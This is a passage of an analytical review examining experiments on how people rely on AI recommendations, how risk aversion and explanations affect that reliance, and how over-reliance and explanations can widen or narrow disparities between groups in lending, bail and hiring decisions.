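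Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of weighing every recommendation against their opinion, and that they get a rest when the AI gives none. Confident people reported less mental effort with the selective AI, 2.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the rise must have some other cause. The researchers also asked about effort at the end, when people's answers could already reflect how they had behaved.

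Every question had two good answers and the AI always recommended one of them, so the experiment can't measure how selective advice affects over-reliance. A designer who withholds doubtful predictions will show users fewer wrong ones. But if confident users then become more willing to accept the predictions they do see, they may catch fewer of the wrong ones that remain, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

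### What else the lottery score might measure

The remaining explanation is that risk aversion itself has no effect, and the lottery score correlates with a trait that does. Deference is a good candidate. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, when the AI always gave advice, people who doubted their own skill accepted the advice nearly twice as often as people who were confident in their skill. People's actual accuracy did not explain how they responded when an AI gave no advice, so their opinion of themselves seems to have mattered there instead.

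A modest link between self-doubt and caution with money would be enough to create a gap between the risk groups. Suppose that 80% of risk-averse people doubt their own skill, compared with 60% of risk-tolerant people. At the acceptance rates in that experiment, the risk-averse group would accept 66% of the advice and the risk-tolerant group 59%, even though willingness to gamble had no effect on anyone's acceptance. Schmidt and Biessmann's control group saw no AI output, so its members had nothing to defer to. A general tendency to defer would therefore have appeared in their results as a larger effect of transparency on risk-averse workers.

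Effort is another possible explanation, because people may skip checking an AI when it takes too much work. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) uses the theory of rational inattention, in which people spend their limited attention on information that is worth the effort of getting. A worker in a hurry might take the sure $0.25 every time to avoid working out the lottery, and later accept the AI's label to avoid rereading the review. Her choices in the gambling task would look perfectly consistent, with a very low α, so the parameter that accounts for random clicking would not detect that she was avoiding effort.

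Differences in numeracy might explain the effect on risk-averse workers, since numeracy could affect both how people gamble and how they use an AI. If so, the effect should be strongest when the screen shows numbers, but it looked strongest in the group that saw no confidence score. That difference may be due to chance, so it is only slight evidence against this explanation.

If one of these traits is responsible for the gap between the risk groups, the gap should shrink or vanish when researchers compare people with similar levels of that trait. Effort is the easiest to test by experiment, because researchers can change how much people gain from it. A larger reward for being right should affect how closely a person reads before deciding but, by the argument at the start of this section, not which label she prefers given what she believes.

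Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, varied the reward and measured risk aversion. They asked 85 Mechanical Turk workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. After answering, the workers saw an AI's prediction, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some got a flat payment. For each mistake, the others lost $0.80 of a $2 bonus in one set of eight reviews and $0.10 of a $1 bonus in another.

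Afterwards the workers made ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one, such as an even chance of $2.00 or $1.60 against an even chance of $3.85 or $0.10. Haduong and Smith measured risk aversion by counting the safer choices. They found neither the extra caution towards the AI's advice that they had expected from risk-averse people nor the blind trust that Schmidt and Biessmann reported, though both were equally plausible. The rate at which workers kept a right answer despite wrong advice fell by 0.001 for each extra safe choice. At that rate, someone who made ten safe choices would resist wrong advice only one percentage point less often than someone who made none.

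Haduong and Smith conclude that the score doesn't predict reliance on AI, and suggest that the lotteries may not have captured how these workers approach risk. Only 8% of the sample, about seven people, had low scores, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also included no explanations. A second experiment, with 76 other workers, added explanations in the form of highlighted words selected with LIME, but Haduong and Smith left risk aversion out of the analysis because it had predicted little in the first experiment. They therefore did not test whether explanations affect risk-averse people more.

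Their results on pay give the effort account little support. In the first experiment, workers with $0.80 at stake switched to right advice more often than those on flat pay (p = 0.008), but were no better at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.995). Workers with $0.10 at stake were worse at resisting it than those on flat pay (p = 0.013). The pressure may have been weaker than the researchers intended, because three $0.80 mistakes used up the $2, and someone guessing would make about four mistakes in eight reviews. Final accuracy was 48% or 49% in every group. If the workers couldn't tell fake reviews from real ones, trying harder wouldn't have helped them spot the AI's mistakes.

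The p-values should also be treated with caution. The effect with a p-value of 0.008 was 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is far too small to be significant with 85 people, so the test probably counted each decision as if it came from a different person. With highlights on the screen, the workers with $0.10 at stake again resisted wrong advice less than those on flat pay, and Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlights were too persuasive. Yet when they compared the two experiments directly, highlights had no significant effect on resistance to wrong advice, and the estimated effect was a very slight increase in resistance.

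## How over-reliance becomes unequal treatment of groups

A bank's AI recommends approving or rejecting loan applications, and a loan officer decides. Among applicants who deserve a loan, the AI wrongly recommends rejecting 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The officer approves every deserving applicant the AI recommends approving, and follows 40% of its wrong rejections in both groups. She therefore turns away 4% of the deserving applicants in group A and 8% in group B.

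The bank then adds explanations, and the share of wrong predictions she follows rises to 60%. She now turns away 6% of deserving applicants in group A and 12% in group B. The gap between the groups has grown from 4 percentage points to 6, but a deserving applicant in group B is still twice as likely to be turned away, so a regulator who looked only at the ratio would see no change.

The officer treats both groups alike, but she accepts more of the AI's mistakes, and the AI makes more mistakes about group B. If she accepted all the AI's mistakes, the gap in her decisions would equal the AI's gap of 10 points.

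Real officers also overrule some of the AI's correct approvals. Let e be the share of a group's deserving applicants whom the AI wrongly rejects, W the follow rate on those wrong predictions, and U the share of correct approvals that the officer overrules. Then:

wrongful rejections = e × W + (1 − e) × U

If W and U are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

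gap = (e for group B − e for group A) × (W − U)

The gap widens when W rises or U falls. In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong advice, which raises W and lowers U. If W rises from 40% to 60% and U falls from 10% to 5%, wrongful rejections fall from 13% to 10.5% in group A but stay at 16% in group B, so the officer makes fewer mistakes overall but only group A benefits.

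Unequal errors of this kind occur in practice. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The algorithm's training data did not include race or ethnicity.

### When people follow the errors unevenly

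The ratio changes too if the officer's follow rate differs between the groups. In this table she again approves everyone whom the AI rightly recommends:

| | AI's wrong rejections (A, B) | Follow rate on them (A, B) | Officer's wrongful rejections (A, B) | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 10%, 20% | 40%, 40% | 4%, 8% | 4 | 2 |
| Follow rate rises equally | 10%, 20% | 60%, 60% | 6%, 12% | 6 | 2 |
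| Follow rate rises more for B | 10%, 20% | 50%, 70% | 5%, 14% | 9 | 2.8 |
| Equal AI errors, equal rise | 10%, 10% | 60%, 60% | 6%, 6% | 0 | 1 |
| Equal AI errors, larger rise for B | 10%, 10% | 50%, 70% | 5%, 7% | 2 | 1.4 |

As with the earlier loan officer who accepted every recommendation, over-reliance adds no disparity when the AI's errors are equal across groups and the officer follows its recommendations equally often for each group.

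Officers could follow wrong predictions more often for one group because they find a rejection more believable when it fits a stereotype. The rates could also differ without any prejudice if different officers handle the two groups. Suppose the 2020 finding is right, and risk-averse officers follow 70% of wrong predictions while the others follow 50%. If the risk-averse officers handle 80% of group B's applications and 20% of group A's, then officers follow on average 66% of wrong predictions for group B and 54% for group A. Assigning applications to officers at random would remove that difference.

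Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found some evidence that the same people respond to a risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. They asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the chance that defendants would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. Some workers also saw a risk score. Green and Chen measured the score's influence as the share of the gap between the average unaided estimate and the score that closed when workers saw the score. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both.

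If people's unaided estimate was 30% and the score was 40%, influences of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones imply average estimates of 36.8% and 35.4%. The difference is small, and the evidence for it is mixed. Measured in percentage points, higher scores raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.076). Higher scores also had more influence when the defendant had more prior convictions, which the score had already taken into account. Green and Chen did not separate right scores from wrong ones, so 0.68 and 0.54 don't measure how often people followed wrong predictions.

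### How caution can widen the gap

A decision maker can create disparity without following a single wrong prediction. Imagine 100 defendants in each of two groups, with these accurate estimates of their risk:

| Estimated risk of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 60 | 40 |
| 10% to just under 20% | 25 | 25 |
| 20% to just under 30% | 10 | 20 |
| 30% or more | 5 | 15 |

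A judge who detains everyone whose risk is 30% or above detains 5 people from group A and 15 from group B. If she becomes more cautious and lowers her threshold to 20%, she detains 15 and 35. The gap doubles from 10 people to 20, even though she applies the same threshold to everyone, while the ratio of group B to group A detentions falls from 3 to about 2.3. Lowering the threshold again, to 10%, adds 25 people from each group and leaves the gap at 20. So extra caution widens the gap only when the higher-risk group has more people between the old threshold and the new one.

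Judges' caution may come from fear of criticism rather than risk aversion. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. If one group has more members labelled high-risk, more of these extra pre-election detentions will fall on that group.

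### Less certainty about a minority

Risk aversion in the strict sense can lead to unequal treatment even of groups that are equally able on average. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer uses group membership to fill in what she doesn't know about an individual. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) considers an employer who judges applicants by a test that is less reliable for a minority, perhaps because its designers had the majority in mind.

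A sensible employer gives a less reliable score less weight, and relies more on the group's average. If she is risk averse, she also deducts something for the uncertainty that remains:

value of applicant = r × score + (1 − r) × group average − k × (1 − r) × variance of ability

Here r is the test's reliability, from 0 to 1, and k is the strength of her dislike of uncertainty, which is zero if she is risk neutral. Let ability average 50 in both groups, with a variance of 100. If r is 0.8 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, and the risk-averse employer's k is 0.1, applicants are worth this much to her:

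| Test score | Risk neutral: majority | Risk neutral: minority | Risk averse: majority | Risk averse: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 55 | 56 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 45 |
| 40 | 42 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

The risk-neutral employer values strong minority applicants less than majority applicants with the same score, and weak minority applicants more, so the average valuation is the same for both groups. The risk-averse employer also deducts 2 points from every majority applicant and 5 from every minority applicant, which leaves the average minority applicant 3 points behind the average majority applicant.

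An AI with few minority cases in its training data could be unreliable in the same way. An explanation that gave the employer real information about minority applicants would shrink the deduction. An explanation that only made her feel better informed would also shrink it, but she would then be trusting a poor test too much.

The argument has limits. If the deduction were large, employers and minority workers would both gain from a better test, so one would expect somebody to develop it. The argument also applies only to outcomes that vary by degree, such as a worker's productivity. For a single loan that the borrower either repays or doesn't, a 10% chance of default is the same risk however much evidence the lender's estimate is based on. Having little evidence would deter an ambiguity-averse lender, but not one who was only risk averse.

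### Do risk scores make people weigh risk more heavily?

Two larger studies examined how algorithmic advice affects decisions and racial gaps. Neither tested explanations or measured anyone's personal risk aversion, so they are relevant to how advice might lead to disparities but don't directly test the 2020 finding.

One experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), recruited 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Only some saw a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation. About a quarter of all the workers estimated risks, and the others made decisions. Asking decision makers to estimate risk as well would have drawn their attention to it, so Green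 and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the decision makers' own beliefs about risk. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score about people who seemed equally risky.

In the bail task, seeing the score made decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. In the study's model, the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28% to 22% for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but raised it from about 70% to 79% for one with a perceived risk of 60%. White defendants gained more from the score because their perceived risk was lower on average.

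Detention fell for both races, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 percentage points to 10.4. Averaging defendant by defendant gives a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6. Green and Chen used simulations to isolate the change in how people weighed risk. In the simulations, the gap was 5.6 points if the score changed only people's estimates, and 7.5 if it changed the weighting as well. They report p < 0.001 for this 1.9-point difference, but the test seems to compare sets of 1,000 simulated runs, and with enough runs even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

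Part of the steepening may come from people agreeing more about each defendant's risk. Without a score, individual opinions of a defendant probably vary widely around the average, which flattens the link between average perceived risk and decisions. If a shared score brings opinions closer together, that link will look steeper even if nobody cares more about risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out greater confidence as an explanation, but this does not rule out greater agreement.

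In the loan task, workers who saw the score had about twice the odds of rejecting an applicant at the same perceived risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. Green and Chen describe these workers as more risk averse, meaning stricter at a given level of risk. The score cut average estimates of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. In the simulations, when only the estimates changed, the rejection rate fell to 14.9%.

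This result has a weakness, because the workers who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy and the decision makers did not. If the decision makers paid less attention to the score, many of them would still have thought the applicants were risky and rejected them for the same reasons and at the same rate as before, which would look like new strictness in the analysis. They did not ignore the score completely, since applicants whose estimated risk fell further also tended to get more favorable decisions. The loan data did not record race, so the experiment can't show whether the extra rejections would have widened a racial gap.

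### Kentucky's bail judges

Albright studied real decisions in Kentucky, where an official would describe a case to a judge by phone and the judge would decide within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that they are more likely to plead guilty while there.

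The official could also mention whether a checklist of 12 questions rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, which was about 90% of cases. The rating method stayed the same. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which had been optional, and this may explain some of the rise. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright estimates that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, she finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points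 (30–40%) for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

Albright's comparison by race appears in the March 2024 version but not in the 2025 version. Lenient decisions rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. In a direct test, the difference was 8 points, significant at the 5% level. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score were treated similarly. Afterwards, white defendants with low or moderate scores consistently did better than Black defendants with the same scores. These estimates are not corrected for judges who had previously ignored the ratings, so their exact sizes are less certain than those in the 2025 version.

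Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law in his or her own way, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had changed their decisions less. An invented example shows how this opens a gap even if every judge is even-handed:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in lenient decisions, for both races |
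|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in a mostly white county | 95 | 5 | 20 points |
| Judge in a mixed county | 60 | 40 | 5 points |
| Average rise across both counties | 14.2 points | 6.7 points | |

Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places. That would fit the idea that judges are penalized for mistakes the recommendation doesn't excuse, but other differences between counties could also explain the pattern. The link between judges' responses to the recommendation and the share of Black defendants was no longer significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural.

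In Kentucky, following the recommendations more closely would have narrowed the racial gap. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so if judges had always followed the lenient recommendation and required money bail from everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. Greater reliance on an algorithm widens a gap when its advice is more unequal than the decisions people would otherwise make, but here the advice was less unequal than the judges' actual decisions.

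## What explanations do when the AI's advice is discriminatory

An explanation could make people more or less likely to follow discriminatory advice. A loan officer who sees that the AI marked an applicant down for being a woman may ignore the advice, or may treat the explanation as a reason to agree. If the explanation lists only factors that seem legitimate, the officer may never suspect that gender played a part.

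An explanation's effect probably depends largely on what it reveals. It may name a protected feature, a characteristic such as race or gender that discrimination law covers. Or it may name only a proxy, a fact that partly stands in for a protected feature, as attending a women's college does for gender. Many explanations reveal nothing about the bias.

### Explanations that show race or gender

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI suggested an answer for each biography. Six of its answers were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Someone who accepted every answer would have mistaken 75% of the female professors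 for teachers, but none of the male professors.

All participants got the same answers from the AI, but the explanations differed. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw highlights from a model that relied on gendered words, such as "she" and "husband". A third saw highlights from a model that relied on words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten".

Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors and 21.9% of the men professors for teachers, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, and job-related highlights widened it. Yet accuracy hardly changed, going from 59.5% without highlights to 58.0% with gendered ones and 56.9% with job-related ones.

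Highlighting gendered words closed the gap in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes about women professors, but they also mislabeled more men professors as teachers when the AI had been right. The evidence for each shift alone is weak (p = 0.083 for the first, p = 0.078 for the second).

People who thought the AI was unfair overruled it more often, but the ratio of good overrulings to bad ones stayed about the same. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of its answers, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. People also rated the model that highlighted job-related words as much fairer, 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.5, although its answers were identical. A company could therefore make a discriminatory system look fair by choosing which words to show.

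Two other experiments showed people a protected feature and found the reverse. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin had Mechanical Turk workers act as travel agents bidding for a night's stay in New York. They analyzed data from 459 people. Workers earned a larger bonus for a lower bid, as long as it met the host's hidden asking price, which an AI predicted. One version of the AI predicted much lower prices for Black hosts, and the researchers trained another to treat the races almost equally.

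Some workers also saw colours on the listing's 21 features, which showed how far each had raised or lowered the prediction. With the biased AI, the colours showed that the host's being Black had lowered it. Wang and colleagues measured the average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to white hosts, as a share of the client's budget:

| | Median gap, all ten listings | Median gap, two near-identical listings |
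|---|---|---|
| Less biased AI | −0.4% | −0.8% |
| More biased AI | −8.2% | −3.2% |
| No explanations | −1.1% | 0 |
| Explanations | −2.3% | −3.6% |

Explanations widened the gap against Black hosts on both measures (p = 0.025 and p = 0.032). On a $200 budget, they added about $2.40 to the gap across all ten listings and $7.20 on the near-identical pair. The AI's own bias had a much larger effect across the ten listings, adding about $15.60.

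The bottom two rows pool both versions of the AI, though only the biased one gave race much weight. Among people who used the biased AI, the difference between those who saw explanations and those who didn't was not statistically significant. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that explanations protected Black hosts, but it doesn't show that seeing race in the explanation caused the harm.

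A low bid to a Black host could also make sense for the bidder, because Black hosts in the data asked for less, $134.60 on average compared with $161.80 for similar listings with white hosts. A worker could earn more by following the biased AI, so the advice was discriminatory without being wrong. Counting how often people follow wrong predictions would miss some of this harm.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a similar conflict into their data. They assigned invented genders to applicants in real records from a lending website, so that women had repaid on time less often than men. An AI trained on these records predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the study. Of the 350 participants, 119 saw each applicant's gender and 231 saw a university in its place. Some also saw a bar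 chart of how much each of six facts had counted for or against the applicant.

When the chart included gender, people noticed the bias and rated the AI as much less fair than people without the chart did. They still followed the bias, and their rate of favourable decisions for women fell by 13 percentage points. The 4-point fall for men was not significant.

It isn't clear why gendered highlights narrowed the gap in one experiment while a gender bar widened it in another. One plausible reason is that the gendered model in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment gave people no reason besides gender to accept its predictions. If an AI calls someone a teacher because of the word "she", people who reject that reason have no other reason to agree. A chart with six facts, or a listing with 21, gives them acceptable reasons to agree even if they reject the discriminatory one. One of Goyal and colleagues'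 participants supported a "late" prediction for a woman, reasoning that her other negatives pointed the same way. But the tasks and the measures of disparity also differed, and nobody has varied the number of innocent-looking reasons while holding the rest constant.

### Proxies, and what happens when people know about them

The participants who saw a university had a harder job. The AI never used their applicants' gender, but it marked down women's colleges, and most people don't know which colleges those are. Goyal and colleagues compared decisions with and without the chart before telling anyone about the bias:

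| Effect of adding the chart | Gender in the chart | University in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Favourable decisions for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Favourable decisions for men | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

When the bias worked through a proxy, people followed it without noticing, and some adopted it as their own opinion. One participant who saw the chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the colleges all had similar rankings.

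Participants then learned that the AI had favoured women at only about 65% of the rate for men, well below the 80% threshold that US guidelines use as a warning sign, and judged ten more applicants. Some of those whose screens showed universities also saw which colleges had mostly women students. Among participants with the chart, the first disclosure alone raised the ratio of women's rate to men's by 0.10, and both disclosures together raised it by 0.16. Without the chart, neither changed the ratio significantly.

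Compared with giving people neither explanations nor disclosures, the chart with one disclosure changed the ratio by −0.03 and the chart with both disclosures changed it by +0.03. Neither change was significant. The disclosures mostly offset the chart's harmful effect, so the results are a weaker case for combining explanations with disclosures than they appear.

Even that improvement is uncertain. Every participant got some disclosure before the second set of applicants, so practice could explain part of the change. The disclosure also told people what ratio they ought to reach, and some may have just aimed for it. One participant remained unmoved, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

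A coding choice may also make participants look more compliant than they were. Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the AI, even though some participants wrote that they answered "neutral" because they had noticed the bias.

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) studied advice from a model that had no access to race either. The model scored defendants' risk of reoffending before trial from facts such as age and prior convictions, which may partly stand in for race. The researchers had 559 people each score 30 defendants from 0 to 10. Some saw no AI score, some saw only the score, and four other groups saw the score with an explanation. The explanation either listed the factors that had pushed the score up or down, or described changes to the defendant's record that would have reversed the result.

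Ibrahim and colleagues measured disparity as the difference between Black and white defendants in false positives, meaning harmless people whom participants judged to be high risk. None of the four kinds of explanation significantly reduced this disparity compared with the score alone. With roughly 90 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

People who saw the complete list of factors judged the model's fairness better than other participants did. They gave lower ratings when the model they had used made more false positives about Black defendants. But they relied on the less fair models as much as on the fairer ones.

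Participants also had their own suspicions about the AI. In every group that saw its score, people adjusted the score downwards more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points with the score alone and as much as 0.59 with one kind of explanation, though Ibrahim and colleagues report no test of whether explanations enlarged it. One participant assumed from the start that the algorithm would be racist, so they lowered its scores for Black defendants. People can make such corrections without seeing an explanation, and the corrections apply to right scores as well as wrong ones.

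### Explanations that reveal nothing about the bias

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used an extreme case to test how much detail could hide. Their "AI system" applied a single rule to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam: Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone (94.8%).

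All 83 participants saw eight graduates' profiles and the system's predictions. One group saw little more than that. A second also saw the system's accuracy figures. A third saw those figures, charts comparing each graduate with others, and the real exam results of three similar graduates. All of this was true, but none of it mentioned the rule.

The third group agreed with the system 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined (p = 0.0025), and also over-relied on it more (p = 0.008). Since everyone saw the same predictions, the extra material must have caused the difference. This material also seemed to make the discrimination harder to notice. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, though nobody in any group worked out the rule completely.

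Correll and colleagues did not report separate results for Black men, so their figures measure agreement with a discriminatory system, not the disparity in people's own decisions. Greater agreement probably widened that disparity, because someone who followed every prediction would have failed all the Black men and passed everyone else. But some of the extra agreement could have been with predictions that other graduates would pass.

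In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, the disparity widened when people saw the job-related highlights. People shown these highlights corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men who were teachers (p = 0.011).

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer. The 294 participants chose one job candidate from each pair they saw, first for 20 pairs alone, then for 20 with an AI's recommendation, then for 20 alone again. Most pairs had a man and a woman. In these pairs, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others.

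Half of the groups also saw an explanation, for example, that the AI would have picked the other candidate if she had been better educated. The AI had chosen by gender alone, and the software then explained the choice by finding a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker. Only eight of the 294 participants reported any systematic bias.

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI (p = 0.123). When equally qualified candidates competed, average agreement ranged from 63% to 75% across the groups. When people later chose alone again, those who had seen no explanations had moved towards the gender the AI favoured, while those who had seen explanations had moved away from it. Kuhl and Bush found this interaction significant (p = 0.003) and suggest that the explanations provoked people into resisting the AI.

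That may be so, but the result rests on little data. To separate bias from a preference for better candidates, Kuhl and Bush used only pairs in which the man and the woman had equal total scores, and only 130 participants saw such pairs both before and after using the AI. Given the spread of the scores, about 8% of pairs would tie by chance, or roughly one of the 14 mixed pairs in each phase. So most people's "shift" is probably the difference between one or two choices before using the AI and one or two after. The researchers also seem to have recruited the four groups one after another, rather than dividing one pool at random.

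Wang and colleagues looked for the same kind of lasting change, but when their workers bid without the AI in a second round, neither its bias nor its explanations made a detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as finding a lasting effect. The reversal in hiring is interesting but needs to be replicated.

### Telling people how biased the AI is

Explanations can also show people the AI's bias directly instead of leaving them to infer it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that this made people's decisions fairer. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real criminal records, with races and sexes reassigned so that no group had a worse record than another. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation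 plus a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's ethnic bias and how much each fact contributed to that bias.

For each person, Daish and colleagues measured the absolute difference between accuracy on Black and on white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the AI and the chart (p < 0.001).

People made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, which makes the gaps hard to compare. The absolute gap in accuracy between races can't be negative, so luck alone tends to make it larger than zero, especially when there are few decisions. With four candidates of each race, someone equally good at judging both might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 of each, one extra mistake makes a gap of only about 6 points.

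The size of the chance gap follows from a standard formula. If a person is right with probability p on each decision and judges n candidates of each race, then

average chance gap ≈ 0.80 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

The 0.80 is √(2/π), which converts the typical spread of a bell curve into its average distance from zero. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, so p is 0.6. For decisions made alone, n is 4 and the chance gap is 0.80 × √(0.48/4), or about 28 points. The formula is slightly too high for such small numbers, so the table also gives exact figures from the binomial distribution:

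| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about each race (n) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Chance gap, by the formula | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| Chance gap, exact | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Observed gap between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Observed gap between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

People with no racial bias would have produced almost the whole pattern. The observed gap between races fell by 15.5 points from the first condition to the last, and chance accounts for 13 of those points. The observed gap was about 2.5 points below the chance figure with the AI alone and about 2.6 points below it with the AI and the chart, so adding the chart barely changed that difference.

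The gap between men and women also suggests that the number of decisions was responsible. It shrank by nearly as much as the gap between races, even though the chart concerned only ethnic bias and nobody told participants that the AI might discriminate by sex.

Daish and colleagues anticipated an objection to the unequal numbers. They reply that the variability from this design was non-significant in a simulation they ran on artificial data before the experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. With 48 people, the chance difference between the first and last conditions is almost four standard errors, so it should nearly always have been significant in a simulation of their own measure. Perhaps they simulated signed gaps instead, which would show no difference because they average zero however many decisions people make.

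Ignoring the sign of each person's bias made sense, because opposite prejudices would otherwise cancel out. But the comparison needed equal numbers of decisions.

They also report that the share of parole denials that were right rose from 45.3% when people decided alone to 62.8% with the chart. The first figure is odd. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone whose denials were right less than half the time would have had an overall accuracy below 50%, but the average accuracy was 60%. Someone who denied parole to very few of eight candidates could distort the average share of correct denials, though this is less likely with 32 candidates.

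The researchers made the AI's recommendations correct half the time for every group, so the advice did not discriminate, and even a sound analysis could not have shown that the chart protects people from discriminatory advice. They drew the chart's figures from a random number generator. Participants agreed with the AI 56.6% of the time when they saw the chart and 58.9% of the time when they did not, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.305).

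### People who would rather not know

All of these experiments showed people the explanation whether or not they wanted it. Real software often puts the explanation behind a button. Many people don't press it, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a December 2025 working paper by the economist Alex Chan.

Chan's participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

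Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were keener than others to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially after learning that it might involve race and gender. In one version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, which suggests that people were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

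If 45% of loan officers look at explanations, and an explanation narrows a gap by 10 points among them, it would narrow the gap by 4.5 points overall, assuming the officers who look are typical. They probably aren't, because the officers who gain most from discriminatory advice have the strongest reason not to look.

People can also undervalue explanations when nothing embarrassing is at stake. In a second experiment, an AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose (by 23.7%)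 only when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

### Which explanations changed the disparity

Across these experiments, only one kind of explanation has narrowed a gap between groups with much credibility, and it did so without making people more accurate:

| What the explanation showed | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered words and nothing else | Schoeffer and colleagues | Gap narrowed |
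| Gender among six facts | Goyal and colleagues | Gap widened |
| Race among 21 features | Wang and colleagues | Gap widened slightly, with both AIs pooled |
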